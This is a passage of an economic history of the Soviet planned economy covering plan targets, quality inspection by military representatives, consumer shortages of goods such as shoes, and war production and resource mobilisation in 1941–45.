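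Soviet ministries tried to escape supply shortages by making inputs themselves. Alexander notes that the Ministry of Aviation Industry had plants for aluminium, and for rubber to make its own tyres. Civilian ministries did the same where they could, and Becker cites a Soviet count of sixty ministries and agencies producing building materials. This made sense for a ministry that couldn't rely on its suppliers, but across the country it left many producers working outside their specialities and took good equipment and staff away from the industries that were supposed to supply everyone. Hildebrandt and Staugaard think that insulating the defence sector may have served it in the short run, but probably damaged the technical base it later had to draw on.

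The damage mattered more as weapons changed. A ministry can own an aluminium plant, but it is much harder to own all the suppliers for a modern guidance system, which needs microelectronics, sensors, software and very pure materials, each with its own suppliers and each changing fast. Alexander argues that the state couldn't create a microelectronics industry through the kind of campaign that had produced nuclear weapons and long-range rockets. By the mid-1980s, Becker saw the defence sector relying on a wider and more complicated set of suppliers, many of them civilian, while other programmes competed for priority.

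Economists disagree about how far this weakened the protection of defence. American intelligence estimated that growth in Soviet arms purchases nearly stopped in the mid-1970s. Ericson thinks the leaders had decided that they needed less, which in his terms means a lower *D* that was still fully met. *The defence sector in the economy of a declining superpower* (Davis 2002) finds instead that the protection became less effective between 1976 and 1985, and that defence institutions suffered more of the shortages common in the rest of the economy. Both could be true, but Ericson's explanation is difficult to check because outsiders couldn't observe *D*, and almost any missed target can be redescribed as a lower one. He makes much the same complaint about standard economic models, which can explain any outcome with a suitable choice of planners' preferences. To settle the matter, historians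 would need the targets that the leadership set in those years and a record of which ones the factories met.

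## Why targets must be checkable

A factory's priority decided whether it got steel, but what it made with the steel depended on the measure in its plan target, which economists call a success indicator. Managers do well by making heavy goods if the measure is tonnes, and small goods if it is units. The economist Alec Nove gave the example of window glass. While planners measured it in tonnes, factories made it too thick and heavy. When the planners switched to square metres, factories made it too thin. The right thickness depends on the window, and officials who planned glass as a single total couldn't account for that.

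The best-known story of this kind is a satire about a factory that made only tiny nails when planners counted them and only huge ones when planners weighed them. The Soviet humour magazine *Krokodil* printed a cartoon of a factory that had met its whole target with one gigantic nail. The cartoon suggests that readers knew the problem, but it isn't evidence about any real factory.

Nove used electricity as his example of a product that suits planning. Every kilowatt-hour is the same, so a power station can't meet its target by producing the wrong kind. One control room can run a whole grid, and Nove thought that even in market economies the centre was best placed to judge future demand.

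Most industrial products are less uniform, and the state set most of its important targets in roubles, at supposedly fixed prices. *Plans, Prices, and Corruption* (Harrison and Kim 2006) explains how factories could meet these targets without producing more. A factory would modify a product, tell the planners the new version was better, and get a higher price based on its reported costs. It then made more of the new version and less of the old. Harrison and Kim estimate this hidden inflation by comparing official growth rates with the CIA's estimates of real growth.

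| Growth per year, 1951–87 | Official | CIA estimate | Hidden inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery | 11.2% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Light industry | 5.4% | 4.3% | 1.1% |
| Electric power | 8.9% | 8.1% | 0.8% |
| Fuels | 5.6% | 5.5% | 0.1% |

Over 36 years, machinery output would have grown about 46-fold at the official rate and about sevenfold at the CIA's rate. The figures for electricity are much closer, as we would expect from Nove's argument. But hidden inflation is only a rough guide to how well officials could measure a product, because it builds up when factories keep claiming improvements. A shoe factory that made the same bad shoes every year would add nothing to it.

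### The ratchet effect

Under the ratchet effect, the tightening of targets after a good year, a manager could gain by holding back output. Suppose a manager earns 100 roubles for meeting the target and 2 roubles for each unit above it. This year's target is 100 units, and next year's will equal this year's output. The factory could make 120 units this year but only 105 next year, because its machines are wearing out. If the manager makes all 120, the bonus is 140 roubles this year and nothing next year, when the factory misses its new target by 15 units. If the manager stops at 102 in both years, the bonuses are 104 and 100 roubles. Holding back earns the manager 64 roubles more over the two years, but the factory produces 21 fewer units and the planners never learn that it could have made 120.

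The effect is strongest where the same producer makes the same thing year after year, as in most broad provision. It is mostly absent from one-off projects, because the producer has no future target to fear.

### Rewarding one task out of two

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines jobs with several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. In one example, schoolteachers whose pay depends on test scores may neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking because the tests don't cover them.

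A bootmaker divides the day between making more boots (*t*₁ hours) and making them well (*t*₂ hours). The employer can count the boots but can't judge the stitching. The bootmaker will gladly work 8 hours for a fixed wage, but each hour beyond that is more tiring than the last, so the burden of the work is ½(*t*₁ + *t*₂ − 8)². The boots are worth *t*₁ × *t*₂ to the employer, so if no time goes into making them well, they are worth nothing, however many there are.

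| Pay | Hours on quantity | Hours on quality | Value of the boots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Bonus of 2 for each hour's output | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Bonus of 2 for each hour on either task | 5 | 5 | 25 |

On a fixed wage, the bootmaker works 8 hours and will divide them between output and quality as the employer asks. A bonus for output lengthens the day to 10 hours, but every hour spent on quality now means less bonus pay, so the bootmaker spends none on it, however small the bonus. A fixed wage is therefore the best contract if the employer can't measure quality, though bonuses for both tasks give a better result if the employer can measure both.

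This is an extreme case, because an hour on one task tires the bootmaker exactly as much as an hour on the other, and the unmeasured task is indispensable. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a more general formula. If the employer can measure quantity perfectly and quality not at all, and the worker takes some care anyway, the best bonus rate for quantity is

*B*₁ − *B*₂ × (*C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂).

*B*₁ is the value to the employer of a little more quantity, and *B*₂ is the value of a little more quality. *C*₁₂ is how much harder extra work on quality becomes when the worker does more work on quantity, and *C*₂₂ is how quickly quality work gets harder as the worker does more of it. If *B*₁ is 10, *B*₂ is 8 and the ratio *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ is 0.5, the best rate is 6. If the ratio is −0.5, because practice at one task makes the other easier, the best rate rises to 14.

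The Soviet state paid large bonuses for output and had trouble observing quality, so the model predicts shoddy goods. We can't tell from the model how much better a fixed salary would have worked, because that depends on how much care managers would have taken without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that manufacturers who pay by the piece often monitor quality closely, and the Soviet army also closely monitored the quality of its suppliers' goods.

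### Inspectors employed by the buyer

Every Soviet factory had a quality department, the OTK, which had to approve goods before delivery. But the OTK was part of the factory selling the goods. Markevich and Harrison (2006), in *Quality, Experience, and Monopoly*, describe an OTK chief at an armament factory who refused to pass defective goods without written instructions from the director. The director gave way but sacked the chief two months later.

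From 1930 the army also stationed military representatives (*voenpredy*) in the factories. Most were engineers, and they answered only to the defence ministry. They could enter any part of the factory at any hour, read its production records, reject goods and, if necessary, halt production. Harrison and Simonov (2000), in *Voenpriemka*, count 20,281 of them in 1940, including assistants, and guess that a typical workplace had 30 to 50.

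A rejection left the factory short of its plan, which could cost managers and workers their bonuses and bring in investigators. The plan measured quantity but hardly measured quality, so by rejecting poor goods, the representatives made bad quality count as a shortfall in output.

In the first nine months of 1940, the OTK at munitions factory no. 184 scrapped 2.74 percent of 6.6 million shell cases, and the military representative then scrapped a further 10.5 percent. That so many faults remained after the first inspection suggests that it matters a great deal whom the inspector works for. Pay may explain part of the difference. At one factory in 1947, OTK staff averaged 400 roubles a month, while the army's civilian inspectors got 600 and its officers up to 2,000.

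Some rejection rates were far higher. Early in 1934 the Tula gun factory presented 3,000 carbines for inspection 23,000 times, almost eight times each on average. At two armament factories in 1946–47, the representatives rejected over 40 percent of output. Many of these figures come from audits and meetings about problems, so they are probably worse than average, but they do show that the representatives used their power to reject output.

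### What the factories still bargained over

The army was almost the only buyer of weapons, but most major weapons came from a handful of factories. Harrison and Markevich point out in *Hierarchies and Markets* that the army couldn't refuse everything, or it would have no weapons. Its standards fell during the war. At tank factory no. 183, only 7 percent of the tanks accepted in 1942 had no recorded defects, though this rose to 49 percent by 1945. In July 1943 the army eventually took 99 percent of the tanks industry supplied.

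Markevich and Harrison use a small model to explain why the army and the factories never settled on a quality that made rejections unnecessary. Each year the army expects quality to exceed last year's by *γ*, and it rejects a share of output equal to *β* times the gap between expected and actual quality. Factories respond to rejections by improving, but only as far as they must. Quality eventually stops rising, and the army then rejects a share *βγ* every year. If *γ* is 0.4 and *β* is 0.5, it rejects 20 percent of output. This is the ratchet effect applied to quality. The factories hold quality down because any improvement raises what the army expects next, and the army keeps rejecting goods because quality would otherwise slip.

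Factories also tried to win the inspectors over. In 1933 the security police reported that factories were paying them bonuses, usually according to how much output they passed. This gave the inspectors the same bad incentive as the managers. The defence ministry banned such payments in 1934 and again in 1938 and 1939, and the 1938 order also covered flats, furniture and cars. Markevich and Harrison found only one documented case of attempted bribery, but some of the files may still be secret.

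The representatives were much more lenient about delivery dates. Harrison and Markevich's *The Soviet Market for Weapons* explains this with an example. The army pays 100,000 roubles for 100 good guns, which cost 1,000 roubles each to make. The factory can also make a poor gun for 500 roubles, but that gun is worth only 250 roubles to the army. Finding another supplier would cost the army 45,000 roubles, so it will accept a loss of that size.

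| Delivery | Cost to the factory | Value to the army |
|---|---|---|
| 100 good guns, as agreed | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 40 good and 60 poor guns | 70,000 | 55,000 |
| 70 good guns | 70,000 | 70,000 |

Once the factory has the contract, it can save 30,000 roubles by delivering 60 poor guns among the 100. The army would rather have 70 good guns, which would cost the factory no more than the mixed batch. But a shortfall in number is easy to see, so the factory will agree only if the army helps to hide it.

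The archives fit this prediction. Factories often reported goods as finished when they were still making them, and counted up to 20 days of the next month's output toward the current month's total. In 1944 a military representative and a factory director both signed a telegram reporting that the factory had fulfilled 101.5 percent of its April plan, although they knew the figure included output from May. Military representatives had reported only two of the cases of this kind that Party auditors uncovered. Harrison and Markevich interpret this as representatives overlooking late deliveries in exchange for better quality. The representatives may simply have wanted to keep on good terms with a supplier they couldn't replace.

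The army had the least success with prices. They were supposed to equal planned costs plus 3 percent, but factories held back their cost figures until they were delivering the goods, and sometimes claimed that the figures were too secret for the army's representatives to see. The price then covered whatever the factory said it had spent, including on defective work. In 1935 the army paid 123,900 roubles a tonne for a chemical that cost at most 70,000 to make. Harrison and Simonov found that the government was trying to end such pricing in the mid-1920s, and that Gosplan was still calling for its end in a 1958 review. In 1961 an official reported profit margins of 30 to 40 percent.

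### Easy to measure or hard to refuse?

Soviet weapons were probably harder to measure than electricity, so ease of measurement is a doubtful explanation for their relative success. Tanks and aircraft are complicated machines, and in the 1930s the models changed so often that planners struggled to set prices for them. Boots are much simpler, yet a 1937 audit found that up to half of those the army had accepted at some factories were substandard.

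The rival explanation is that the army was powerful enough to refuse bad weapons. This fits the shell cases better, but the same army bought the boots and paid the inflated prices. Each representative inspecting boots had to cover at least four to six factories, and the army's supply officers had tolerated lower standards. On prices, the representatives often couldn't see the figures they were supposed to check. So the power to refuse helped the army only where its inspectors could see what was wrong and their superiors cared enough to back them.

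A target is therefore a reliable guide to what a producer has achieved only if it meets four conditions:

1. Someone can state the goal.
2. The measure tracks the goal.
3. Someone independent of the producer checks the result.
4. The checker can act on a bad result.

| | Stated goal | Measure tracks it | Independent check | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window glass | Varies with the window | No | Weak | Weak |
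| Weapon quality | Yes, in a specification | Roughly, since trials aren't combat | Yes | Yes, within limits |
| Weapon prices | Yes, cost plus 3 percent | Only if reported costs are true | Often blocked | Weak |
| Army boots | Yes | Yes | Thin | Yes, but little used |

A target that is easy to measure can still be hard to check. Steel is easy to weigh, but in China's steel campaign of 1958–60, officials were judged by the tonnage they themselves reported, so the figures couldn't be trusted. A nuclear test is a far better check, because whether the bomb explodes doesn't depend on what officials report.

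Under Gorbachev, the state tried to give civilian factories independent inspectors modelled on the army's, a system called *gospriemka*. Harrison and Simonov judge it ineffective. Defence factories had first pick of materials and skilled workers, but the army still got good weapons partly by having them make a great many and rejecting the bad ones. Civilian inspectors could also reject bad goods, but civilian factories couldn't all have first pick of the materials and workers needed to make better ones.

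## Why everyday goods fell short

Soviet households had no equivalent of the army's inspectors. A shopper could refuse an ugly coat, but by then the factory had usually delivered it to the state trade organisation and counted it towards its plan. Other shops stocked much the same coats, so the shopper had little chance of finding a better one.

An army can specify one model of rifle and issue it to a million soldiers, but households need many kinds of shoe. If shoes come in ten sizes, three widths, ten styles and two weights (for summer and winter), there are 600 kinds. Demand for each kind differs between towns and changes from year to year. Only the wearer can tell whether a pair pinches, and sometimes only after a week of walking.

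### From the plan to the shoe shop

In a passage reprinted in Econlib's *Soviet Shoes* (2009), the American journalist Scott Shane reports that some of Moscow's longest queues were for shoes, even though the Soviet Union made 800 million pairs a year, more than any other country and over three pairs per person. The fit, designs and mix of sizes were so far from what people wanted that they queued for hours for the occasional pair they liked, which was usually imported. Morgan, in *The evolution of women's footwear*, gives a higher figure of 1,151 million pairs for 1980, probably because it covers more than leather shoes.

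A town can receive more shoes than it needs and still have too few in some sizes. In an invented example, a thousand women need one pair each, and the factory sends 1,200 pairs, divided equally among five sizes.

| Size | Women who need it | Pairs delivered | Pairs unsold | Women without shoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 100 | 240 | 140 | 0 |
| 37 | 250 | 240 | 0 | 10 |
| 38 | 300 | 240 | 0 | 60 |
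| 39 | 250 | 240 | 0 | 10 |
| 40 | 100 | 240 | 140 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,200 | 280 | 80 |

The factory has delivered 20 percent more shoes than the town needs, yet 80 women have none that fit. If buyers also had to choose among ten styles, many more would end up without a pair they wanted.

Information about shoe sizes was lost first, because the plan grouped all footwear together and a factory produced less whenever it stopped to change over its equipment.

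Information about style didn't get from the designers to the shops. According to Brewminate, a central design house for shoes studied fashions and presented its ideas at annual meetings. But the trade organisations' buyers usually chose what the factories would make. Levashova (1971) reports in *Fashion and Economics*, an article in the Party newspaper *Pravda*, that the buyers for coats, shoes and handbags worked separately and knew little about new trends, so they often repeated last season's orders. Their orders were worth millions of roubles, too much to risk on experiments, and nobody was testing new styles in small batches. Officials then took many months to approve each design, its technical specification and its price. By 1971 women were wearing long coats, mostly homemade, while factory-made coats in the styles of the previous two years piled up in warehouses.

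Levashova wanted special shops to sell trial batches before the trade organisations placed large orders. The design bureau where Levashova worked had tried this with women's clothing and found it a good way to gauge demand. So a planned economy could probably have recovered some of the lost information through better organisation.

Information about quality reached the shops. Customers could write in a complaints book that every shop had to keep, and newspapers had to look into readers' letters. In a 1986 study of household budgets, people complained about the quality of shoes in as many as 35 percent of cases. Time's *Soviet Union* reports that only 0.6 percent of Soviet footwear earned the official seal of quality in 1974. But complaints had little financial effect on the factory, because fixed prices didn't fall for bad shoes or rise for good ones.

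Some shortages had simpler causes. The Press' *Shoe shop shelves bare* (1984) relayed a Moscow newspaper's report that shoe shops in Kalinin were empty because producers had missed their targets. Sensible seasonal shoes for girls aged 10 to 15 were impossible to find.

### How households lived

In 1976 the Soviet standard of living was about a third of the American level and somewhat under half the French or West German level, according to Ellison (1984). The gap varied a lot between goods. The CIA's *USSR Review* found that the Soviet diet had nearly caught up with the American one in calories and protein, while housing was still very scarce. Urban housing space had fallen from 8.3 square metres per person in 1926 to 6.7 in 1940, and the war then destroyed much of the housing.

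Estimates of time spent queuing differ widely. The Christian Science Monitor's *Waiting, Waiting* cites a Soviet newspaper's figure that in the early 1980s the average Muscovite spent the equivalent of a month's working time in queues each year, or roughly half an hour a day. The journalist Hedrick Smith, quoted by Cowen and Tabarrok, wrote in 1976 that Soviet women were generally thought to queue for two hours every day. Women did more of the shopping, which explains part of the difference, but Smith was reporting a common belief rather than survey results.

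Smith also saw surpluses alongside the shortages. Leningrad could have too many cross-country skis yet go months without dish soap. Yerevan, the Armenian capital, had plenty of accordions, but residents said they had gone weeks without ordinary kitchen spoons.

### A small share and poor use of it

Soviet living standards were low both because leaders gave consumption a small share of national output and because the economy used that share badly, two causes that are easy to confuse.

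Ellison blames the small share of Soviet national product that went to consumption. That share fell from 73 percent in 1928 to 64 percent in 1950 and 55 percent in 1980, as more went to investment and defence. If consumers had still received 64 percent in the late 1970s, and total output had been the same, they would have had about a sixth more, raising Soviet consumption from 33 percent of the American level to roughly 39 percent. The small share therefore explains only a modest part of the gap, and most of the gap must come from lower output per person.

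Collier's *The "Welfare Standard" and Soviet Consumers* measures part of the damage from poor use. The study first estimates how households in twelve market economies, eleven of them in western Europe, divided their spending in 1975 at different incomes and prices. It then estimates what people with those preferences would have bought in the Soviet Union in 1976, with Soviet incomes and official prices, if the shops had stocked everything they wanted.

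| Roubles per person, 1976 | Actually spent | Would have spent |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 382 | 492 |
| Beverages | 149 | 67 |
| Clothing | 159 | 88 |
| Footwear | 40 | 26 |
| Household supplies | 22 | 45 |
| Rent | 43 | 61 |
| All spending, including other items | 1,151 | 1,151 |

People who couldn't get the food or housing they wanted spent the money on other things, including clothes and drink. They bought about 55 percent more footwear than they would have chosen, which fits Shane's production figures. They would have freely bought that much only if footwear had been about a third cheaper and food 38 percent more expensive.

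Collier measures the mismatch by the share of its spending a household would give up to be able to buy whatever it liked at official prices, which is about 12 percent. For a household that kept its whole budget, this freedom would be worth as much as a 14 percent rise in spending (1 ÷ 0.88 = 1.14). By these rough figures, supplying the right mix of goods would have been worth nearly as much to consumers as going back to the 1950 share.

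The 12 percent is probably too low in one respect. Collier uses fifteen broad categories, so a pair of shoes in the wrong size counts as much as a pair that fits, and time spent in queues doesn't count at all. But it could also be too high, because Soviet tastes may have differed from Western ones. The method implies that Soviet consumers wanted three times as much tobacco as they bought, which is hard to believe.

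Much was wasted before goods reached the shops. Poor transport and storage destroyed 20 to 30 percent of the wheat crop before it reached the mill, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Gorbachev's Economy*, and livestock needed twice as much feed as in the United States. Leaders had already assigned these resources to food. Much of their spending on farm machinery also did little good. Time found that most peasants still worked by hand in the 1970s, partly because spare parts were chronically short.

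### When leaders gave consumers more

Soviet leaders gave consumption a higher priority after Stalin died in March 1953. Zile notes in *Law and the Distribution of Consumer Goods in the Soviet Union* that retail trade grew by 23 percent in the second quarter of that year. The rise was so sudden that at first it looked as if the government had simply released goods from its stocks.

Leaders could evidently make households better off by giving them more, but the longer-term gains required production. By 1958, Nikita Khrushchev, who led the country until 1964, had raised investment in agriculture to two and a half times its 1953 level. Farm output grew by 55 percent between 1950 and 1960. Consumption per person grew by 3.9 percent a year from 1963 to 1973, and by 1973 there were 295 television sets and 142 refrigerators per thousand people.

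Planners couldn't end the queues by raising output, because incomes rose while most official prices stayed fixed. Suppose a shop has 100 pairs of boots at 20 roubles, and 120 people want to buy them at that price. If the factory raises output to 120 pairs, but wages rise enough that 145 people want boots, the queue gets longer even though more people get boots. Queues are therefore a poor measure of how much households have. A higher price would shorten the queue, but the boots would then go to whoever could pay most.

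Illegal and semi-legal trade made the imbalance worse. Kim and Shida (2014), in *Shortages and the Informal Economy in the Soviet Republics*, used archival surveys of household budgets to compare all fifteen republics from 1965 to 1989. Their measure of shortage divides households' disposable money income by the stocks in official shops. They found that shortages and informal trade increased each other. People in the informal economy took materials away from official production and could spend their earnings on scarce goods in official shops. Because the measure counts unwanted goods as supply, it could show a shortage easing when shops had only accumulated goods that nobody would buy.

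By 1988–89, Kotz and Weir, in *Economic Reform*, describe ever-longer queues and more rationing, three years into Gorbachev's reforms.

### What reached almost everyone

Some civilian programmes did reach nearly the whole population. Literacy among people aged 9 to 49 rose from about 57 percent in the 1926 census to about 87 percent in the 1939 census. The Soviet Union eliminated smallpox in the 1930s. In 1960 the health ministry set out to give oral polio vaccine to everyone between two months and twenty years old.

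Housing improved later. In 1957 the Party promised to end the housing shortage within about twelve years. Builders across the country used a few standard designs, mostly for five-storey blocks, many of them made of factory-built concrete panels. The stock of urban housing more than doubled between 1950 and 1965, although the cities also grew quickly.

These programmes suited planners because, like electricity, their product was uniform and easy to count. Every child needs the same vaccine, so planners didn't have to account for families' preferences. Apartments varied more in quality. Builders delivered the required floor space, but many tenants got leaking joints and thin walls. The state was also much better at organising mass vaccination than at treating illness, which requires a different decision for each patient. The CIA thought that problems in health care had contributed to rising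 death rates.

Uniformity alone did not ensure supply. Square metres of housing were as easy to count in the 1930s as under Khrushchev, but space per person fell because the state built so little. Spoons, needles and thread are simple, fairly uniform goods, but they often disappeared from the shops because nobody powerful was pressing for them. Khrushchev's apartments had both a standard design and a leader who insisted on them. Agriculture also received leaders' attention and a great deal of money after 1953, but farming is hard to standardise because conditions differ from field to field and the weather changes every year. Farm output rose, but with much waste.

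Literacy, vaccines and apartments also last. People who have learned to read don't need to learn again, and a concrete apartment block stands for decades even if it leaks. But a growing child needs new shoes in a larger size every year. Market economies also relied heavily on governments for schooling and vaccination, so these successes don't show that a command economy was better at providing them.

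The Soviet state did best where leaders kept pressing for a product that could be made to a few standard designs and didn't need constant replacement. The division between military and civilian goods doesn't explain this record, since mass vaccination worked while the army struggled to get decent boots. The size of the task doesn't explain it either, since a city could go without spoons while the state housed tens of millions of people.

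## Soviet war production, 1941–1945

During the Second World War, Soviet leaders put weapons above everything else, and Soviet factories made them in huge numbers to a few standard designs. Germany invaded on 22 June 1941 and soon held some of the country's best farmland and many of its mines and steelworks. Yet in 1942 Soviet industry built four times as many tanks and self-propelled guns as Germany. Harrison (2000) compares the two countries' output in *Industrial mobilisation for World War II*.

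| Thousands built | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks and self-propelled guns, Soviet | 2.8 | 6.6 | 24.7 | 24.0 | 29.0 |
| Tanks and self-propelled guns, German | 2.2 | 3.8 | 6.2 | 10.7 | 18.3 |
| Combat aircraft, Soviet | 8.3 | 12.4 | 21.7 | 29.9 | 33.2 |
| Combat aircraft, German | 6.6 | 8.4 | 11.6 | 19.3 | 34.1 |
| Guns, Soviet | 15 | 41 | 128 | 130 | 122 |
| Guns, German | 6 | 22 | 41 | 74 | 148 |

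Soviet war production was within 5 percent of its peak by the end of 1942, eighteen months before German production began to level off. But the Soviet economy also nearly collapsed that year, partly because so much had gone into weapons.

### Mass production before the war

Between 1930 and 1940 the Soviet Union built nearly 30,000 tanks and more than 40,000 military aircraft. Most of those still in service in 1941 were lost almost immediately or proved unusable, and many of the new arms factories stood in the invaders' path. In Harrison's view, the lasting benefit of this buildup was experience of mass production (*Stalinism and the Economics of Wartime*, 2008). Craftsmen in the arms factories used to make their own small improvements to approved designs. This kept interrupting production, and a pin from one factory might not fit a socket from another. In the mid-1930s the government forced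 the factories to adopt standard, interchangeable parts, despite strong resistance.

Standard parts made long production runs possible. From 1941 to 1945, Soviet factories built about 143,000 aircraft of 23 models, and one factory built 15,000 Il-2 attack aircraft. At the start of 1944, Germany was making 42 types of aircraft and the Soviet Union 18. The eight largest Soviet runs supplied three-fifths of the aircraft, but the other 62 averaged only 900 each.

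By 1943 the average weapon cost about three-fifths of what it had cost in 1940. The workforce of the specialised arms industry grew by roughly half between 1940 and 1942, while its net output almost quadrupled. Longer hours explain some of the rise in output per worker. In engineering and metalworking, net output per worker in 1942 was two and a half times the 1940 level, but net output per hour was only 1.8 times as high. The army's inspectors also accepted more defects during the war, so the fall in cost for a weapon of the same quality was probably smaller than the figures suggest.

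### Moving the factories

Soviet war planners assumed that the army would fight at the frontier, so nobody had planned how to save the factories behind it. *Industry and the Economy* (Harrison 2008) describes how quickly Stalin began to improvise. On the second day of the war, he told the managers of Leningrad's Kirov tank factory to look into moving to the Urals. The next day, he ordered the country's main tank armour mill moved from the southern port of Mariupol and set up a committee to run a general evacuation.

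By the end of 1941, more than 1,500 enterprises had moved east, nearly half of them to the Urals. A smaller wave followed in 1942, when the Germans advanced on Stalingrad. By a rough estimate, the evacuation involved up to an eighth of Soviet industry's assets. The railways had to carry troops and supplies west while carrying machinery east, often to towns that had no housing or electricity ready. The Kharkov tractor factory left in October 1941 and was delivering tanks again after seven weeks. Other factories were still idle at the end of 1942 because they had no workers.

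A tank plant in Chelyabinsk, in the Urals, needed a heavy press to stamp turret parts. Installing one normally took four to six months. The managers brought in camp beds and food so that work never had to stop, and the press was running within two weeks. This account comes from the memoirs of the official in charge and may not be typical, because managers whose machines were left in the snow had less reason to write memoirs.

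Harrison (1988) finds in *Resource mobilization for World War II* that local officials and managers often evacuated plants without Moscow's permission, and that civilian factories started converting to war work before anyone told them to. The prewar mobilization plans were often superficial or fanciful, but people had learned from them to act at once if war came.

### How much went to the war

The share of output that went to the war is hard to measure because relative prices changed so much. Weapon prices fell by about 40 percent between 1940 and 1943, while food prices in the free markets rose tenfold. Suppose a country makes 20 guns and 80 loaves, each worth one rouble, so that guns are 20 percent of output. In wartime it makes 60 guns and 40 loaves. At the old prices, guns are now 60 percent of output. But if a gun now costs 0.6 roubles and a loaf costs 2, the guns are worth 36 roubles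 and the loaves 80, so guns are only 31 percent of output. Soviet officials knew about this effect and put the defence share of national income in 1942 at 38 percent in current prices but 57 percent in prewar prices.

Harrison (1998), in *The Soviet Union*, rebuilt the accounts at prewar prices from more than 250 series of physical output. The row below for civilian uses shows national product plus net imports (mostly Allied aid), minus defence.

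| Billions of roubles at 1937 prices | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross national product | 253.9 | 218.7 | 166.8 | 185.4 | 220.3 |
| Net imports | 0.0 | 0.3 | 7.8 | 19.0 | 22.9 |
| Defence | 43.9 | 61.8 | 101.4 | 113.2 | 117.2 |
| Civilian uses | 210.0 | 157.2 | 73.2 | 91.2 | 126.0 |
| Defence as a share of national product | 17% | 28% | 61% | 61% | 53% |

In 1942 the national product was a third lower than in 1940, but defence spending had more than doubled. The output left for civilian uses therefore fell by 65 percent. Gross investment was zero because the country ran down its stocks by as much as it spent on new buildings and equipment. That spending was too small to replace what wore out.

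In December 2008, Harrison put the fall in total consumption between 1940 and 1942 at about 60 percent, but in a text revised in August 2009 he wrote that consumption had halved. The later figure is better to use, though the accounts above are compatible with either. In both texts, he put consumption per head in 1943 about 40 percent below the prewar level. Total consumption fell further than consumption per head because tens of millions of people were under German occupation.

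### The near collapse of 1942

Almost everything except weapons and the army shrank. These percentages are calculated from Harrison's figures for the net output of each sector.

| Net output, 1940 = 100 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence industry | 369 | 455 | 498 |
| Civilian industry | 40 | 43 | 51 |
| Agriculture | 39 | 44 | 65 |
| Transport and communications | 53 | 61 | 71 |
| Construction | 30 | 32 | 42 |

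In peacetime, Soviet planners protected heavy industry and made households bear the shortages. In 1941 and 1942 they also took resources from the civilian industries that arms factories depended on, including steel and fuel, whose output fell as much as that of consumer goods. Arms factories could not make weapons without metal, electricity, trains and workers who had enough to eat.

The invasion caused much of the decline in agriculture and civilian industry. The working population on Soviet-held territory fell by 37 percent between 1940 and 1942, so output would have dropped steeply under any policy. But each sector lost about 60 percent of its output, which suggests that the mobilization made the decline considerably worse. The comparison is rough because the lost regions were unusually rich in coal, steel and grain.

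*Soviet National Accounting for World War II* (Harrison, 1993) calls the mobilization of these years "far-reaching, violent, and uncontrolled". Stalin gave each of his deputies a task and the power to issue decrees. Beria was responsible for guns and ammunition, Malenkov for aircraft, Molotov for tanks and Kaganovich for the railways. Harrison finds that nobody systematically coordinated these tasks with one another or with the civilian industries that supported them. Moscow controlled a few essentials and told everyone else to rely on "local resources". When imbalances became intolerable, leaders dealt with them through crash programmes. At critical moments near the front, recruiters even took skilled workers out of the arms factories to fight.

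Harrison (2005), in *The USSR and Total War*, explains the danger using two minimum levels of spending. The military minimum is what it takes to replace the army's losses. The civilian minimum is what it takes to keep the population alive and replace worn-out equipment. Suppose the military minimum is 90, the civilian minimum is 100, and the country has only 175 to spend. If the army gets 100, it grows, but civilians get only 75, so workers die and machines break down. The next year the country has less than 175 to spend, and keeping the army at 100 means cutting civilian spending further. Harrison conjectures that Soviet output in 1942 was too small to cover both minimums.

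The losses of 1942 fit his account. At least 2,000 civilians a day died prematurely behind Soviet lines, a disproportionate number of them in besieged Leningrad or in the labour camps, where one prisoner in five died that year.

At the end of 1943, B. Sukharevskii, an official at Gosplan, reported that national income in 1942 had been 85 billion roubles lower than in 1940, in current prices, while defence spending had been 56 billion higher. The state therefore had to find 141 billion roubles. Net imports supplied 10 billion and a reduction in losses 1 billion. The other 130 billion came out of civilian uses, two-thirds of it from consumption. Sukharevskii later argued that the state could draw on such sources only once, since a used-up stockpile cannot supply another year of war. By 1943 the arms factories could process far more metal than the steelworks were sending them, so making more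 weapons required putting resources back into steel.

### Peasants as the last claimants on food

Soviet leaders had seen a war economy collapse before. In the First World War, Russian factories switched to weapons and stopped making the cloth and metal goods that peasants bought. The peasants had little reason to sell grain, so they ate more of it themselves, and the army and the towns got what was left. The resulting hunger in the cities helped bring about the revolution of 1917.

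Stalin reversed this order with collectivization, which began on a mass scale in 1930 and merged more than twenty million small farms into large ones under state control. The state now took its compulsory deliveries of farm produce, known as procurement, first, and the peasants lived on what was left. Harrison reports that the state took 38 percent of the grain harvest in 1940 and 47 percent in 1942, as yields collapsed. Its share of meat rose from 43 to 68 percent, but these figures are too high because they divide the live weight of the animals taken by the weight of the meat produced.

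The state took a larger share of the harvest, but the harvest shrank so much that the state still received less grain. If the harvest fell from 100 in 1940 to 40 in 1942, roughly in line with farm output as a whole, deliveries to the state fell by half, from 38 to about 19, and the grain left in the villages fell by two-thirds, from 62 to about 21. The number of collective farm workers also halved, because of the occupation and the conscription of men. The army took many of the horses too, and one woman from a farm near Moscow remembered eight or ten women pulling a plough together.

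Hunger was widespread, but Leningrad was the only city that suffered famine. Official rations covered about half the population, but only a privileged minority of essential workers could live on them alone. Everyone else also needed food from garden plots or the markets where peasants sold their own produce. Peasants who still had food to sell could charge so much that farming households saved nearly two-fifths of their cash income in 1942. Stalin wiped out most of these savings with a currency reform in 1947.

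Harrison judges that collectivization was a net gain for the war effort, although it had been a disaster in peacetime. It destroyed much of the country's livestock and caused a famine that killed millions in the early 1930s. Without it, farms would have produced more food by 1941, but the state would have found it harder to collect that food once it had nothing to offer the villages in exchange. This is an informed judgement, since Harrison doesn't estimate the size of either effect, and it doesn't count the people who died in the 1930s.

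### Recovery and foreign aid

In 1943 total resources grew by about 50 billion roubles in current prices, according to Sukharevskii's report, and only 15 billion of this went to defence. The rest went to civilian uses, and investment gained more than consumption. Arms output kept rising, but steel, fuel and transport now recovered too.

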